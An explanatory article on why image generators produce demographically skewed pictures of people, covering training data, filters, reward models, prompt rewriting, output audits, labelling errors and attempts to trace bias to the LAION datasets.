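# Why image generators produce biased pictures of people: training data, inadequate testing or deliberate design

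## How an image generator is built, and three explanations of bias

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E and ChatGPT Images, Google's Gemini and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its tools alone produce 4 billion pictures a week.

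A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" names a role but no race, gender or other group. This is an unspecified prompt, so the picture will show traits the user didn't choose. The results have drawn opposite complaints. OpenAI found that one of its test models answered the prompt "a ceo" almost exclusively with pictures of men. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini for a German soldier from 1943 and got soldiers of several ethnic backgrounds, according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024).

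Both are cases of output skew, meaning that the mix of groups in the generated pictures differs from a stated baseline. The baseline might be the training data, the workforce, the population, an even split or the historical record. Critics of the chief executive pictures usually compare them with the workforce or an even split, and critics of the soldier pictures compare them with the historical record. People have blamed such skews on unrepresentative training data, careless testing and deliberate design. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how a generator works.

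### From a prompt to a picture

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on bias in these systems, describes the three components that current designs share: a text encoder, a generative backbone and a decoder. The text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The backbone, the large central network, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by the embedding, until a picture remains. This process is called diffusion. To save computation, the backbone works on a compressed version of the image, which the decoder expands to full size.

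Some newer systems work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the risks and testing of the image tool in ChatGPT, describes the tool as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. The tool is also part of the chat model itself, whereas DALL·E was a separate program.

Image generation is partly random, so one prompt can produce a hundred different engineers. A skew relative to the actual workforce or an even split therefore shows up only across many pictures, and a single picture of a male engineer doesn't prove it. But if the baseline is the historical record, a single picture can be wrong.

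Smith and colleagues argue that all three components can introduce skew. An encoder may place "doctor" closer to words for men than to words for women, which narrows the result before any drawing starts. The backbone may produce only the most likely kind of person for a role. Compression may discard fine detail that was rare in the training pictures, such as particular skin tones or facial structures, and the decoder cannot restore it. They infer this last point from how compression works, so it deserves less weight than a measurement would.

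### Where the mix of people can change

A developer starts by collecting captioned pictures. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI used hundreds of millions of them from the internet. Its more recent sources also include material from commercial partners, users and hired trainers, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The captions matter as much as the pictures, because the model learns what an engineer looks like from images whose captions contain the word "engineer".

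An automatic classifier then filters out pictures that the developer does not want the model to learn from, typically violent or sexual ones. This can change the mix of people in the dataset even if the filter makes no reference to race or gender. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset in which half the pictures show cats and half show dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and a model that learns from them will probably draw more cats than dogs. Filters also remove harmless pictures. OpenAI set its own filters to miss as little unwanted material as possible, and they discarded about 5% of the dataset. Most of the discarded pictures were harmless.

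In training, the network adjusts its internal numbers until its pictures resemble the training pictures with similar captions. A network that did this perfectly would reproduce the mix in its data, including any skew. In practice, the outputs are often more skewed than the data, an effect called bias amplification.

Many developers then tune the model with a reward model, a second program that scores pictures for quality or for how much people are likely to like them. Developers use reward models to filter datasets, adjust the image model towards higher scores, pick the best of several finished pictures and compare rival systems (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Bias at the End of the Score*). The scores are usually based on human choices. PickScore, a widely used reward model, learned from a web app where anonymous visitors typed a prompt and picked the picture they preferred.

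Those choices reflect tastes in people as well as in pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several reward models built on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces. Many of these models start from CLIP, a general model for matching images with text, and the pattern seems to appear only once preference training begins. It was weaker in ImageReward, another such model, whose raters had the instructions that put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference. If that is the reason, the wording of those instructions can affect whose face appears in a picture. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) similarly traces gender and ethnic bias from datasets of human choices into the reward models that learn from them.

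Optimising a picture for a score meant to measure quality can drastically change who appears in it. Abdel Magid and colleagues paired pictures of people from particular groups with prompts that mentioned no group, then adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward score. With ImageReward and a similar model called HPS, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people ended up classified as pictures of White people. The experiment used one optimisation method on fast, one-step image models, so the figure may not apply to commercial products.

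Data collection, filtering and training finish before a user types a prompt, but a reward model can also influence the starting noise or the choice among finished pictures afterwards. In many products, a language model also edits the prompt before it reaches the image model, a step called prompt rewriting. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2024 and examined the rewritten prompts. "Generate a banana" became a short paragraph about a ripe banana on a white background. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. When they asked for "rich people" without "a group of", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity.

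Their most useful test for locating a skew used the prompt "a successful person". All twenty pictures showed what looked like a young white man in Western business dress, in an urban office. The office and the suit came from the rewriting, since the longer prompts typically described them. But none of the twenty rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so those features must have come from the image model. A single picture can therefore carry skews from two stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduced a "thinking mode", in which the system goes beyond rewriting a basic prompt by reasoning about it and searching the web before it draws.

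Output filters check the finished picture and block it if it breaks the developer's rules. Similar checks on the prompt can stop a request earlier. Both change the mix of people shown whenever they block pictures of one group more often than pictures of another. Smith and colleagues call this censorship bias, and cite a system that refused the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo".

Testing is the last chance to notice these problems before release. For the GPT-4o tool, OpenAI ran prompts that didn't specify demographics, such as "a doctor", twenty times each and classified the people who appeared. In pictures of individuals, 79% were men and 67% were white, compared with 86% and 90% for DALL·E 3. More than half of the prompts for an individual produced only one gender in all twenty tries. OpenAI also tested for the opposite fault, showing diversity where it is historically inaccurate,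 with prompts such as "The founding fathers". The pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

OpenAI's 2026 cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its later card for 2.5 don't include similar figures. The tests they report measure how well the safeguards block sexual, violent, hateful and other forbidden images. OpenAI may still count who appears in images when the prompt doesn't specify, without reporting the results in these cards.

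### Three explanations and how they combine

The data explanation is that a skew comes from the make-up of the pictures and captions the model learned from. The oversight explanation is that a skew reached users because the developers failed to test for it or to act on their test results. The design explanation is that a skew results from something the developers chose to build in.

The three explanations address different questions: where the skew arose, why nobody caught it, and what the developer was aiming at. Suppose a generator draws nineteen out of twenty engineers as men. Most of the training pictures with "engineer" in the caption show men. The developer chose to tune the model with a reward model to make the pictures more pleasing, and this raised the share of men further. Nobody counted the men and women in the generator's pictures before the launch. All three explanations are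 true of this generator, so proving one does not refute the others, although people often argue as if it did.

The tuning in this example also shows why the word "design" should be used carefully. The developer chose the reward model to get pleasing pictures. The extra men are a side effect, meaning a result of a deliberate choice but not its aim, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A demographic intervention, by contrast, is a step the developer adds specifically to change which groups appear, though it can have side effects too.

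Google's account of the Gemini pictures combines deliberate design with oversight. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return a single ethnicity. This deliberate tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which was an oversight. Raghavan also wrote that Google did not intend the result. This is compatible with both explanations, since a company can intend a general policy without intending its effect on a request for a soldier of 1943. The post does not discuss training data, but it mentions problems with earlier image generators, and Google's wish to avoid pictures of only one ethnicity makes most sense if an untuned model tends to produce them.

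Any of the three explanations can be stretched to cover every case of bias. Developers choose their data, so every data problem could be called a design choice, and every skew that reaches the public has got past whatever testing there was. A design explanation is informative when it identifies a particular choice and gives reason to think the skew would have been smaller without it. Checking the data explanation requires comparing the generator's outputs with its training set. The evidence for or against inadequate testing is what the developers tested, what they found and what they did next.

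The oversight explanation does not easily fit the GPT-4o figures. OpenAI tested the tool, found that men and white people predominated, published the numbers and released it. The company acknowledged that more work was needed, but also wrote that its data did not imply a single "correct" balance. Whether this was a failure depends on a standard that few people in the field have set. Smith and colleagues found that studies commonly name an ideal, such as an even split, and measure the distance to it without saying how much distance is acceptable.

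### What "representative" can mean

People who blame the training data usually call them "unrepresentative", a word that obscures disagreement about which baseline to use. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the term's history and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone", because a speaker has to specify who is being represented and in what way.

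In one sense, a representative sample mirrors a population. The statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, called such a sample an "approximate miniature" of the population. By this standard, if a quarter of engineers are women, a quarter of the pictures of engineers should show women.

A sample can also be representative in the sense that it covers every group well enough for a model to learn from. A group that makes up 1% of the population will make up 1% of a proportional sample, which may be too few pictures for the model to draw its members well. A developer who wants good coverage will therefore deliberately collect more pictures of that group than its share of the population would give.

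The political sense is older than either. A representative stands for other people, and on one view does so by being like them. Chasalow and Levy point out that this likeness can have symbolic value and inspire trust, regardless of statistical accuracy. People who complain that no woman appears in pictures of chief executives may be objecting to who gets to stand for the role, and citing workforce figures alone will not answer that objection.

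They also note that people use "representative" to mean typical, which may be the most misleading use for image generators. Suppose that 70% of the people in some job are men. The most typical picture shows a man, so a generator that always gives the most typical picture will show men 100% of the time. Each picture is defensible on its own, but the set doesn't match the mix of people in the job.

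People can object to an image generator's pictures even if they reflect society accurately. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard rate for two thirds of the standard benefit, and cited census data on death rates as the justification. Campaigners replied that death rates need not stay the same after slavery, and that equal treatment was a matter of right whatever the rates were. The first argument was about whether old data can represent the present. The second would apply even if the data were perfect, as would a similar objection to a generator that copied an unequal workforce exactly.

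### Why it matters which explanation holds

The cause of the bias matters partly because it affects how we assign blame. Developers seem to deserve different responses depending on whether they inherited a skew from the internet's photographs, saw the test results and released the product anyway, or built the skew in on purpose, even if the resulting pictures are identical. Legal duties can differ too, since some rules against discrimination depend on a person's purpose and others on the effect of their actions.

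Baum and Villasenor ask whether developers will counteract skewed data mainly by editing prompts or by improving the datasets themselves. Adding the words "diverse and representative" to their prompts produced pictures of more varied people, but the image model's defaults stayed the same for anyone who left the words out. Improving the data may not be enough either, because a reward model could still skew the output of a generator trained on a perfectly balanced set of photographs.

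## Counting who appears in the pictures

Most of the evidence on bias in image generators comes from output audits. An auditor generates many pictures from each of several prompts that don't specify gender or race, labels the people in them by apparent gender or race, and compares the totals with a baseline. Because this requires no access to the model or its training data, outsiders can audit commercial products as well as models that anyone can download. The 2023 audits that established the method, by Bianchi and colleagues and by Luccioni and colleagues, found that occupations were stereotyped and white men predominated in pictures from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. Audits of newer generators have produced much less consistent results.

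### From prompts to percentages

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, audited four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote five prompts for each of 20 occupations, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and generated 20 pictures per prompt from each version, or 8,000 in total. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even in ten occupations historically associated with women, such as teacher and hair stylist, it labelled 57.6% as men. The share of men was 77% in the two oldest versions, rose to 81% in the third, SDXL, and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

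Gupta and Brown also compared a small sample from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five occupations. Men made up 70% on average, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion versions. But they picked those occupations because the Stable Diffusion pictures of them were especially stereotyped, so almost any other generator would have had an advantage.

The margin of error depends on the number of pictures. If a share *p* of *n* pictures show men, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share near one half, that is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 pictures and about 22 with 20. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 45% of its teachers as men, which on 100 pictures can't be distinguished from an even split.

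This margin covers only the randomness of the generator, and the wording of the prompt can matter far more. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, requested 400 pictures for each of four near-synonyms. With OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" produced 99% men and "someone" produced 27.5% men. The overall figure of 71% men is an average across the four phrases, so a different choice of synonyms would have changed it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women for all four phrases, from 86.5% to 99.5%.

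Results can also depend on who is asking. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) used WhatsApp to ask Meta's generator, Emu, for pictures of a politician. When they used a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag, and when they used a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian.

### Errors in the labels

A generated person has no actual gender or race, so the labels describe only appearance. Most labelling programs offer just two genders, and auditors disagree about racial categories. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) follows the US census and includes Hispanic people as a category. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) omits the category on the grounds that nobody can reliably identify Hispanic people by sight.

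Researchers can test a labelling program on pictures whose prompts specified a gender and race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports such a test on 40,000 pictures from eight generators, using four racial categories. The face-analysis program FairFace was right 99% of the time on gender and 88% on race, while DeepFace was right 81% of the time on gender and 80% on race. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that DeepFace did better on pictures from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 93% accuracy on gender and 88% on race.

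Errors like these do more damage when they affect men and women unequally. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepFace recognised 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women in plain portraits from Stable Diffusion 2.1. If a generator drew 50 men and 50 women and DeepFace made errors at these rates, it would label nearly all the men correctly but about 24 of the women as men, so the auditor would count 74% men. FairFace recognised 97% of the same women, so the faces themselves were not the main problem.

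DeepFace's errors also varied with the version of the generator. On portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it recognised 76.5% of the women and all of the men, so it would count an even split as 62% men. An auditor comparing the two versions would report a 12-point improvement even if the mix of people had not changed. The errors varied with expression too. Among women from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised 69% of those whose prompt included "happy" and 11% of those whose prompt included "unhappy". If a generator draws stern judges and smiling receptionists, the difference in expression alone may lead DeepFace to overcount men among the judges.

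Gupta and Brown relied on DeepFace, so these errors could affect their results. One of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the program on 48, which is better than expected from Doh and colleagues' figures. Because the sample was small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Even if it were that high and every error labelled a woman as a man, about 63% of the people would be men, so the overall finding holds.

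The figures for single occupations are less reliable. DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, whereas Hammad and Sowah, who sorted their pictures by hand, found no men among SDXL's 50 nurses. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap, but DeepFace probably also mislabelled some women as men.

Race labels need even more caution. In Balestri's study, DeepFace classified about 96% of the people in each generator's pictures as white. Yet when the prompt was "a person", the average skin tone in Google's pictures was 5.1 on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Balestri attributes some of the darker colouring to makeup, but DeepFace may also have labelled some people white when a human viewer would not have.

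### Conflicting results for DALL·E 3 and for German prompts

Hammad and Sowah generated 50 pictures for each of 30 professions with four generators. The open models SDXL and Stable Cascade drew every chief executive and every doctor as a man. In DALL·E 3's pictures, by contrast, women were the majority in 28 of the 30 professions, making up 78% of chief executives, 82% of surgeons and 73% of pilots.

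In OpenAI's own test, described earlier, 86% of DALL·E 3's pictures of individuals showed men. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), another audit, found a roughly even split. These results need not contradict each other, because the prompts differed and OpenAI can change a product without changing its name. DALL·E 3 also rewrote the prompts it received, so the auditors did not fully control what they were testing.

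Klassert and colleagues compared English and German prompts for 151 occupations in five generators. They generated four pictures per prompt and used FairFace to label the faces. The share of white faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones. For DALL·E 3, the share rose only from 43% to 46%, perhaps because its prompt-rewriting step translated the German into English.

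Their gender results are harder to interpret. In technical occupations, 74% of the faces were male with English prompts and 66% with German ones. In construction, the share fell from 86% to 70%. These figures do not show that German reduces the skew, because a quarter of the German prompts used the feminine form of the job title, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant. Klassert and colleagues excluded these prompts from one of their bias scores, but they do not say whether they excluded them from these percentages. With masculine job titles alone, more than 80% of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 were male.

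They also compared the pictures with German employment statistics. For every generator except Playground, men made up a smaller share of the pictures of technical work than of the technical workforce. The feminine prompts may have contributed to this too. The official figures cover broad sectors that only loosely match the 151 occupations.

### Skewed compared with what?

Whether pictures of pilots count as skewed can depend on the baseline. In Gupta and Brown's study, the three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew between 80% and 88% of pilots as men. If the labels are right, the version at the top of that range drew 88 men in 100 pictures, which is heavily skewed compared with an even split. But 91% of American pilots are men, and with 100 pictures the difference between 88% and 91% is well within the margin of error, so the pictures are not detectably skewed compared with the workforce.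 Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, at 98%, drew too many men by both baselines, and DALL·E 3, at 27% in Hammad and Sowah's audit, drew too few by both.

Whether newer versions appear fairer can depend on the baseline. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, by Gupta and Brown, reports an average distance from an even split of 28.9 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 29.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is no progress. Compared with the American workforce, however, the average shortfall of women shrank from 27 points to 20 between the same versions.

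Researchers who use the workforce as the baseline must still decide which workers to count. About 48% of American scientists are women, but the figure is roughly 20% for physicists and 75% for psychologists, and the prompt "a scientist" doesn't specify a field. "Cleaner" could refer to janitors, 29% of whom are women, or to housekeeping staff, 89% of whom are women.

A generator's pictures can differ greatly from a population's racial makeup and still show a wide range of people. Mucher and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 150 prompts, which named occupations, places or surnames, and compared the results with the US census. Of the three generators they tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo departed furthest from the census figures but produced the widest range of skin tones. The team calls the meaning of "unbiased" a normative question and leaves it to the institutions that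 use the audit.

Some studies of "bias" do not count people. *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested pictures of 100 everyday objects, and a model could lose points for adding a tree when the prompt asked only for an apple. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues report that general-purpose models are becoming less biased, but because they measured objects, this only seems to contradict Gupta and Brown.

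Asking the public does not settle the question either. Klassert and colleagues invited visitors to a website to compare sets of pictures and vote for the less biased generator. In the 251 English comparisons, Midjourney finished just ahead of DALL·E 3, although 70% of Midjourney's faces were white and most were male. The lead was too small to mean much, but these voters clearly gave less weight to an even mix than a statistical score would.

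### The world as it is, as it ought to be, or as the user means it

Besides accuracy, one argument for showing the world as it is is that it helps people notice inequality. Silk (2024), in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, points out that women run about ten percent of Fortune 500 companies. If generated pictures suggest a much higher share, people may not notice the real inequality and will be less prepared to do anything about it. This argument is weakened by the fact that people rarely look at generated pictures as a sample. Someone who asks for one picture of a chief executive and gets a man learns nothing about how many chief executives are women. Even a generator that matched the statistics perfectly would inform only people who looked at many of its pictures.

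Silk also gives the case for showing the world as it ought to be. Pictures in which doctors are always men and nurses always women could perpetuate the stereotype, and a young person who looks up chief executives should not find only men. This argument applies even to a single picture, because one picture of a woman in charge can be an example to someone. But somebody has to choose the ideal, and an even split is not obviously right for every occupation. Hammad and Sowah ask whether engineers, company leaders or the public should make that choice.

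Following what the user means avoids imposing one ideal on everyone. A request for a German soldier of 1943 refers to a particular army, so the historical record supplies the baseline. An illustrator who asks for doctors for a children's book may want variety, while a documentary maker may want the actual workforce. But an unspecified prompt often doesn't distinguish these users, so the developer has to guess, and the guess can be crude, as with Emu's flags. A user who pictures every engineer as a man does, in a sense, mean a man, so following that meaning would reproduce the stereotype. This standard is also hard to audit, since an auditor who sends the prompt "a doctor" fifty times has no particular doctor in mind.

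The strongest reason to follow the user's meaning is that it explains why the soldier and the chief executive should be treated differently. If the prompt refers to a particular group of people, the pictures should reflect the facts about that group. If it doesn't, the developer has to choose between a realistic mix of people and an ideal one, and counting who appears in the pictures can't settle which is right.

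### Inferring a cause from a count

If an audit finds that 90% of the engineers a generator depicts are men, auditors cannot tell from that count alone whether the skew came from the training captions, a reward model or a hidden instruction.

Comparing successive versions does not solve this problem. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) measured the attractiveness of faces from 27 generators and found that it changed between releases. The study could not identify the cause, because releases differ in training data, tuning, filtering and architecture all at once. The same applies to the fall in the share of men from 81% to 70% between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

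BiasIG includes a cleaner comparison, in which Luo and colleagues tested SDXL and three faster models that developers had trained to imitate it, a process called distillation. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the baseline, SDXL scored 89.3 and the faster models scored between 85.8 and 87.8. All four share the same origin, so SDXL's original training data probably cannot explain the drop. However, distillation can involve new training pictures, so this was not a controlled experiment.

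The pattern of a skew across many prompts can also help identify its cause. Stereotypes learned from data should skew pictures of pilots towards men and pictures of nurses towards women, whereas a general instruction to show more women would skew both towards women. Hammad and Sowah report that DALL·E 3 drew between 65% and 83% women in seven professions where men are the majority. The real shares of women they cite vary more, from about 6% of airline pilots to 39% of doctors. This suggests a general rule applied regardless of profession. The rewritten prompts that OpenAI's interface returned support this directly, because they specified gender and ethnicity.

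Without the rewritten prompts, the inference would be weaker. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) found that Midjourney can return nearly identical pictures for unrelated prompts. The Tagalog word "pagpag", for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face. They attribute such pictures to the model falling back on generic patterns when it does not recognise a prompt. This can happen without an added rule, but it is less likely to explain pictures of pilots and surgeons, who will appear often in any generator's training data.

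Balestri disclaims any attempt to infer what developers intended, but later suggests that the high share of women in Google's pictures may be an overcorrection by deliberate diversity measures. However, DeepFace found no Black or Asian people among Google's 1,600 pictures in the audit, which would be a strange result for a general diversity policy. A measure aimed only at gender could still explain the share of women, as could a reward model that favors a certain kind of female face, and the audit cannot distinguish between them.

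Luo and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to infer a cause of bias from the pictures generators produce. They wrote 47,040 prompts, tested eight generators with eight pictures per prompt, and labelled the people using a model whose race labels matched those of human annotators in 98.6% of test pictures. They compared the results with American employment statistics for occupations and with the world population for everything else.

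Luo and colleagues compare favourable prompts, such as "rich", with unfavourable ones, such as "poor". If a generator simply had too few training pictures of Black people, it should draw too few of them in both contexts, a pattern the researchers call "ignorance". If it draws too few Black people as rich and too many as poor, they call this "discrimination" and attribute it to associations the model has learned.

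They turn this into a score that starts at 0.5. Let *p* and *q* be a group's share of the pictures for the favourable and unfavourable prompt, and let *p*₀ and *q*₀ be the baseline shares. Each pair of prompts changes the score by a weight times (*p* − *p*₀)² + (*q* − *q*₀)². The score rises if the group's share is above its baseline for one prompt and below it for the other, and falls if it is on the same side for both. Scores above 0.5 indicate discrimination, and all eight generators scored between 0.62 and 0.66.

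This is good evidence that scarcity is not the whole explanation, but with a score so close to the middle, scarcity could still explain much of the bias. The classification also depends on the baseline. Suppose 60% of the rich people and 30% of the poor people in a generator's pictures are white. With a baseline of 25%, white people are overrepresented in both contexts and the pair counts as ignorance, but with a baseline of 45%, they are underrepresented among the poor and the same pictures count as discrimination.

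Other results in BiasIG support the idea that context matters. When SDXL Turbo was prompted with "tennis player", 51% of the players were women. Adding "South Asian" reduced this to 22%. Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few pictures of South Asian sportswomen. This would be a narrower kind of scarcity, affecting a combination of traits, and their score is not designed to distinguish it from a learned stereotype.

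Even where the argument against scarcity succeeds, the training data could still explain the bias. Luo and colleagues themselves trace the associations to stereotypes in the training data, and conclude that the content of the data matters as well as the number of pictures from each group. Tuning could also be a cause, since people who rate pictures of "a rich person" may bring the same stereotype to their choices. Researchers have to examine the training data itself to find out whether the captions link wealth or poverty with particular groups.

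## Tracing the bias back to the training data

Researchers can compare a generator's pictures with its training data only if the developer has published that data, and the developers of many commercial products have not. OpenAI has not released DALL·E's training pictures or the details of its architecture, so Hammad and Sowah could not tell which of the two explained DALL·E's unusual results. Knowing only the size of a dataset helps little. Meta trained Emu on 1.1 billion captioned pictures and then on a few thousand carefully selected ones, and either set could influence who appears in Emu's pictures.

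The early versions of Stable Diffusion are the main exception, because they learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned pictures from the web. Much of the evidence about training data therefore concerns models from 2022. It may not apply to newer products, in which prompt rewriting and reward models also affect who appears.

### Who appears in the data, and next to which words

Until recently, researchers who blamed the data had to rely on samples, because nobody had published labels for all the people in a web dataset of this size. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label everyone in a related dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures. Some links had stopped working, so they used the 376 million pictures they could still download in September 2022.

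The researchers first ran a program that draws a box around each person in a picture. Automatic gender labels became unreliable when a side of the box was shorter than 30 pixels, so they discarded the smallest boxes. This left almost 200 million people in 108 million pictures. A human annotator checked 200 pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them.

Girrbach and colleagues had three AI models label the gender of 3 million of these people. They then trained a faster program on 100,000 examples on which the models generally agreed, and used it to label everyone. On two other datasets, the program's labels matched human labels 95% and 90% of the time.

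Race was harder to label. The team trained a similar program to use seven racial and ethnic categories, and two people checked its labels on 648 pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with the two people was 0.64, and their agreement with each other was 0.65. The program therefore agreed with them about as well as another person would have, but people often disagree about race in photographs.

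About 42% of the people in the dataset appeared to be men and 35% women. The rest were unclear or in boxes that contained both men and women. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The program could not assign a race to more than half of the people.

The gender imbalance in the training data is milder than audits of outputs might suggest. Among people with a clear gender, about 55% were men, which cannot by itself explain why a generator draws nine out of ten engineers as men. It matters more which people appear next to which words.

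Girrbach and colleagues studied 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest". They compared each group's share of the pictures captioned with these words with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share of the crime-related pictures was 57% higher than their share of the dataset. Black people's share was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's share was 206% higher, or about three times their share of the dataset. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

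These figures do not show that the captions accuse the people in the pictures. The word list includes "acquittal", "prosecution" and "warrant", and a caption describes a whole picture, so a man in a picture captioned with the word "assault" could be a victim, a lawyer or an actor. However, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions may not distinguish these people from the accused either.

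The team also looked for topics unusually common among particular groups, which bears on whether the data links wealth and poverty with race. Topics associated with Black women included poverty and hunger, and those associated with white men included management. This evidence is weaker than the crime figures because it comes from an AI model's descriptions of each person, not from the captions that image generators learn from. The model that wrote the descriptions may have added its own stereotypes.

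### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the gender associations in the data predict those in the models. They used thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

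They compared these shares with 742,000 pictures they generated with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". For each word, they aimed to get 100 usable pictures from each version, meaning pictures that showed one person of clear gender. They then drew the straight line that best predicted the share of women in the generated pictures from the share in the data, using only words that appeared in at least 100 captions.

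The measure of how well the line fits is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the share of women in the generated pictures for word i, ŷᵢ is the line's prediction for that word, and ȳ is the average over all words. If the line predicts every word perfectly, R² is 1. If it does no better than guessing the average every time, R² is 0. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63.

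The team made a similar comparison for versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. CLIP does not generate images, so they measured how much closer it placed each word to photographs of women than to photographs of men. R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which photographs they used, and was highest for photographs from LAION-400M. They summarise these results as the data predicting 60–70% of gender bias in the models.

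The R² of 60–70% describes how well the data predicts the differences between words, such as a generator drawing more women as nurses than as sailors. It does not mean that the data causes 60–70% of the bias. Suppose that women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the training pictures for three jobs, and 10%, 30% and 50% of the generated pictures. A straight line fits these numbers perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the share of women falls by 20 percentage points in every job. If a developer added a step that shifted every job by the same amount, R² would not reveal it.

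A high R² can also hide exaggeration. If shares of 40%, 50% and 60% in the data become 20%, 50% and 80% in the pictures, R² is again 1, although the model has tripled each share's distance from 50%.

The remaining 30–40% doesn't measure the model's own contribution either, because some of it comes from wrong labels and chance. Some may also come from the data in ways that a straight line between one word and one gender misses. For example, a word that rarely appears with men may still take on a male association from other words that often appear beside it. Curves fitted the results only slightly better than straight lines, raising R² by one to three points.

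The correlation also does not prove that the training pictures caused the bias. The pictures and captions existed before the models, so the models cannot have produced the pattern in the data, but another source of stereotypes could have influenced them. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is not public. If that data contains similar stereotypes, which seems likely, some of the correlation could come from the encoder rather than from Stable Diffusion's own training pictures.

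The comparison is also indirect because Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two datasets to have similar associations. They found a broadly similar mix of people in CC12M, a separate web dataset of 12 million pictures, which makes this assumption more plausible. The CLIP results do not depend on this assumption, since those models were trained on LAION-400M, which the team had labelled.

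The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the chosen words with people who were not white. The crime figures therefore describe the dataset, and the study does not establish how far Stable Diffusion reproduces them. Even for gender, the prediction works much better across a wide range of words than within a narrow one. Nearly all the crime words leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP, but the strength of a word's lean in the data was only weakly related to its strength in CLIP.

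Many words that mostly accompanied women in the training data still produced mainly men in Stable Diffusion's pictures. This complicates the data explanation, because a model that copied its data would have produced mainly women for those words. The result appears in the appendix, and the headline figure does not show it.

### Does the model exaggerate its data?

Researchers often describe a model as amplifying bias when its pictures are more skewed than the actual workforce. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison cannot show whether the model exaggerated the skew in its training data or merely copied it. The difference matters when deciding whether to change the data or the model.

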